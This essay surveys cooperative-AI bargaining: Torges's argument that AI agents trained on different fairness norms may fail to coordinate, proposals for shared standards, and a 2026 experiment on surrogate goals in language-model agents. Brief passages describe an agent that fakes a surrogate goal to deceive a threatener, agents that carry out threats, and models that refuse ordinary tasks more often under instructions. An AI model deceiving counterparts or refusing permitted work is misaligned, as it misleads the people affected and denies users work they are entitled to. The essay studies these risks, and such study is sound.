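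Torges uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky to illustrate the problem. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but each must buy a ticket without knowing what the other has bought. The table uses payoffs from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) and lists the first friend's payoff first.

| | Second friend picks Bach | Second friend picks Stravinsky |
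|---|---|---|
| **First friend picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First friend picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the friends can talk, they can toss a coin. Each then expects 2.5, and neither has much reason to complain. The game is harder when the concerts are not mirror images of each other. In another version, Bach gives the friends 4 and 1, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Three respectable rules then recommend three different things:

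| Rule | What the friends should do | First friend gets | Second friend gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the total as large as possible | Go to Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Do the best for whoever gets least | Go to Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Make the product of the payoffs as large as possible | Toss a coin | 3 on average | 1.5 on average |

Two agents can fail to cooperate because their developers trained them to follow different norms. In one example, two agents choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives the higher total payoff, while Stravinsky gives more to whoever gets least. If one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to protect whoever gets least, the first chooses Bach, the second chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing. A similar failure between agents dividing a territory could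 lead to war.

An agent might refuse a poor offer even when the alternative is war, because other agents could exploit an agent that accepts any offer. If one system makes a threat it thinks is believable and another takes it for a bluff, the first may carry it out.

People from different societies have different ideas of a fair offer. Torges cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. He thinks there is only weak evidence that such differences cause deals to fail, because distrust of strangers may also explain the failures.

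AI models from different companies also seem to bargain differently. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as buyers and sellers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both roles, the buyer got 37.9% of the gains from trade, but its negotiations with other companies' models did not follow that split and had very lopsided results. This supports Torges's premise that separately built systems have different bargaining habits, though a lopsided deal is not a failed one.

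### Why the systems may be unable to choose a rule

Two agents who discuss which rule is fairest can run into the same disagreement again. In the uneven concert game, the first friend gets 4 under the rule about totals and 2 under the rule about whoever gets least, so the friends disagree about the rule for the same reason they disagree about the concert. They could look for a rule for choosing rules, but each candidate would again favour one of them. Torges calls this a series of incompatibility problems "all the way down".

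The series might end quickly in practice, because two sensible agents could decide that any fair rule is better than a war and look for one both can tolerate. Torges accepts that many advanced systems may reason this way, but he sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems. Training might also fix an agent's preferences before it meets the other agent, or a developer might make its agent stubborn to win better deals.

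### Why developers might agree

Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to reach agreement than their future systems will be. They don't know which rule will favour them, so they have less to argue about. They can see that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for everyone, and most people care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning a slightly larger share. They also don't know the best deal available to them, so they are more likely to accept a tolerable one.

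This argument weakens as the companies learn more. A company that expects to have the most capable system may prefer a rule that rewards capability, and its competitors will understand why it prefers that rule.

The timing of developers' decisions also matters. If one developer is clearly ahead and announces its rule, the others do best to copy it, just as someone who wants to go to a concert with a friend should buy a Bach ticket if the friend already has one. In a close race, each developer may commit to its own rule before it sees what the others have chosen. If developers release new versions repeatedly, one may keep its own rule in the hope that the others will switch to it.

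Developers could then build separate but compatible systems, or build one system together. A joint system removes the need for bargaining between the developers' systems, and would be harder for a company to leave. But the developers would have to decide whose goals the system serves and how to run a shared organisation. Torges prefers a joint system if its side effects are acceptable, but he suspects that compatible systems would be easier to arrange. He knew of no case in which competitors had merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem. Countries built the CERN physics laboratory and the International Space Station together, but largely to share costs. Agreements on technical standards, by contrast, are common.

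### What a standard could require

Developers probably could not write a bargaining rule into a modern AI system, because its behaviour comes from training, but they could agree on parts of that training. Torges suggests a shared definition of a fair outcome, common instructions for the people who rate a model's behaviour in negotiations, or a common procedure for high-stakes talks. Companies already publish rules of conduct for their models and could add a shared section on bargaining.

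A standard would also need tests that pair one company's system with another's. Hammond and colleagues observe that companies develop and test their systems in isolation. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that most existing safety tests examine a single agent. Their *GT-HarmBench* contains 2,009 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Regulators could require every new system to pass a trial against those already in use. Later developers would adapt their systems to the first one released. Torges warns that this could encourage companies to rush, since whoever released a system first would choose the rule for everyone else.

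### Surrogate goals

A standard could also include a surrogate goal, which makes a failed negotiation less harmful without settling who should get what. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes such decisions for him. He tells it to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it would treat the threat to run the adverts.

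Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $3,000 and be worth $1,000 to Alice, the adverts would cost Bob $5,000, and his agent gives in 40% of the time.

| Expected result | Alice threatens to run adverts | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain | $340 | $340 |
| Bob's loss from leaving the market | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Bob's loss from threats carried out | $3,000 | $0 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, but Bob's expected loss falls from $4,200 to $1,200. If he had instead told his agent never to give in, Alice's threat could not have succeeded, and Bob would have lost the full $5,000 whenever she carried it out anyway.

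Alice still has no reason to prefer burning money, but Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly more resistant to the original threat. If the agent gave in to the adverts only 38% of the time, that threat would be worth $318 to Alice, so she would choose the harmless threat instead. However, an opponent who has never heard of surrogate goals would then face a more stubborn agent than Bob wanted.

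A badly chosen surrogate goal could also undermine the law. If dishonest adverts exposed Alice to an expected legal penalty of $600, threatening to run them would be worth −$20 to her, so she would not make the threat. But threatening to burn $100 would still be worth $340. The surrogate threat therefore has to cost the threatener as much as the real one, including the legal risk, so in this example it would have to be a threat to burn $700.

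### The 2026 experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advert in its directory. In the matching version, it threatens to burn its own money.

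The researchers compared four methods:

- **Instructions.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They gave a model extra training on examples in which it answered both kinds of threat in the same way.
- **Three steps.** The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat. In a new conversation, it rewrote that threat as an ordinary one. In a third conversation, it responded to the rewritten threat.
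- **Three steps with fine-tuning.** This was the same procedure, but with a model trained specifically to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations are meant to keep the model from knowing that the threat is harmless. If the model knew, it might refuse more often, and the threatener would then go back to real threats.

The researchers mainly measured how closely a model's chance of giving in to a surrogate threat matched its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. They also added 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check for side effects. For instance, a model with the goal of preventing Alice from burning money might waste its user's time campaigning against an art show that burns banknotes.

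| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasons first, over 10 if it does not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. It also had little or no effect on scores in general tests of ability, while plain instructions made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, mostly because it refused more questions.

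The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024. One of them, GPT-3.5, refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business owner could also call the police or run his own adverts. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to give in to pointless threats. Developers may need to fix that weakness before they add a surrogate goal.

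### Would a threatener believe it?

No one in the experiment played Alice, so it did not test whether a threatener would accept the substitute. Alice has good reason to distrust it, because Bob would do best if his agent claimed to care about burnt money, attracted harmless threats and then ignored them. If she suspects this, she will threaten to run the adverts instead.

Bob could let Alice inspect his agent, but he could change it afterwards, and she might discover other weaknesses in it. A standard could help. If a large developer built the same surrogate goal into every agent and an independent auditor tested it, Alice would not have to trust Bob. She could also learn from how the same agent had responded to thousands of other threats.

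Greater transparency also carries a risk. Clifton notes that a country that watches its rival closely can detect a device that makes a threat irreversible, but that a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it. The access that lets Alice trust Bob's surrogate goal could also let Bob see that Alice has made her threat irreversible.

### Norms that form without an agreement

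Developers may end up with compatible systems even if they never discuss the problem. Torges describes several ways this could happen. Two companies might release agents that negotiate badly with each other, receive complaints, and adjust the agents until deals go through. The companies might also copy each other's training methods, or buy the same negotiating software from a specialist supplier.

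Some evidence supports both adjustment and similarity. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) summarises research in which separate agents came to split gains equally when the market rewarded it. It also cites evidence that language models pick up a sense of fairness from their initial training, which for most models draws on much the same human writing. But another study it cites found that further training to win as much as possible destroyed the balance between the two sides. Companies that sell negotiating agents have an obvious reason to train them this way.

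Trial and error also requires failures that people can survive and learn from. Developers would learn a lot from a thousand failed orders for office chairs, but agents that advise governments in a nuclear crisis may never get a second attempt.

Copying a training method does not guarantee that agents will cooperate. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple agents on several games and then matched agents from different pairs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, the new pairs still cooperated. In the uneven concert game, pairs trained with the same method had settled on different concerts, so agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate. Performance fell much further when the two agents followed different ideas of fairness.

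Enforcing a norm can make this worse. In a coin-collecting game, agents that punished partners they thought were cheating sometimes punished a partner that was trying to be fair by a different standard. Companies' agents could do the same if each regards the other's opening offer as a breach of good faith and retaliates.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accepted more than one idea of fairness and could switch if a partner seemed to follow another. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common. But a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. If an agent will accept either concert and its partner insists on Bach, they always go to Bach. Customers may therefore prefer stubborn agents, and if every company sells them, agents that insist on different concerts will again fail to coordinate. The experiments also assumed that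 each agent knew what every outcome was worth to the other, which real negotiators rarely know.

### Do companies keep costly promises?

Recent pledges by AI companies concern the safety of their models, not how the models bargain, but they offer some evidence on whether competitors keep promises when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses loses customers while its competitors continue, and everyone shares whatever safety it gains. Targets of ransom demands face the same problem when they refuse to pay. In a model of the AI race by the research organisation RAND, incentives similarly favour speed until the parties can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

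In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These pledges are easier to keep than a pause would be, because evaluators cost far less and neither company has to stop selling anything. The pledges will be tested when an evaluator objects to a profitable product just before its release.

Later that month, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

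Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or test method. Two companies could therefore both pass after very different examinations. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings would be a natural place to discuss bargaining, which none of the four layers covers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials have since met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor. The deadline makes it easier to see which companies are late, but a company that misses it breaks no law.

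### When an agreement enforces itself

Torges argues, against the pessimism these cases invite, that agreements to coordinate are generally self-enforcing because nobody gains by breaking them. Once both friends have agreed on Bach, the one who prefers Stravinsky gets a payoff of 1 by going along and 0 by going elsewhere.

An agreement to hold back, by contrast, needs inspectors and penalties because each side gains by breaking it, as in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that competition in AI is a different game, but Anthropic's abandoned pledge resembled an agreement of this kind.

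A common rule for dividing gains might therefore enforce itself, because an agent that follows a different rule loses deals. A ban on threats would need outside enforcement, because an agent that breaks it may win more. Surrogate goals also need outside checks, since Bob gains by faking one.

Even a shared rule can break down when the parties meet repeatedly. In the uneven game, the second friend could insist on Stravinsky for three evenings, giving up 1 each time. If the first friend then gives in, the second gains 1 on every later evening and recovers the loss after three of them. Torges adds that a company may sign an agreement and then balk at the immediate cost, or change its mind under a new chief executive.

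### Verification and companies outside the agreement

An auditor cannot tell from a company's written policy how its agent will treat a competitor's agent. The auditor would need access to both companies' systems and enough time to run them against each other. Companies may refuse because a competitor could learn how much their agent will concede. A trusted laboratory could keep the transcripts secret and publish only how often the agents failed to agree. It would have to repeat the test whenever a company updated its agent or changed the agent's instructions.

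No Chinese company signed the White House accord, so it does not cover Alibaba, whose model was one of the three in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. An agreement among a few large companies also cannot control what users do to an open-weight model after downloading it. Developers outside the agreement would have a reason to adopt a common rule for dividing gains if most of their customers' trading partners used it, but that reason would not apply to limits on threats. The signatories could tell their agents to refuse deals with uncertified agents, but this would also shut out honest small developers who cannot afford certification.

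### Competition law

The signatories are competitors, so their agreements could raise concerns under competition law. If their agents negotiate prices for millions of buyers and sellers, a shared rule for dividing gains could influence those prices much as a common pricing algorithm does. A rule that sellers' agents must ask for at least 60% of the gain would look like price-fixing, while a rule that agents may not threaten each other would be much easier to defend. Torges notes that competition law also applies to mergers, so a joint system could face the most serious objections.

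Companies that want to avoid a standard could use this uncertainty as an excuse. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance the subjects that competitors may discuss. The list could include tests for threats and procedures for breaking a deadlock, but exclude prices and release dates. But an agreement to pause is an agreement about release dates, so companies would need explicit legal permission to make one.
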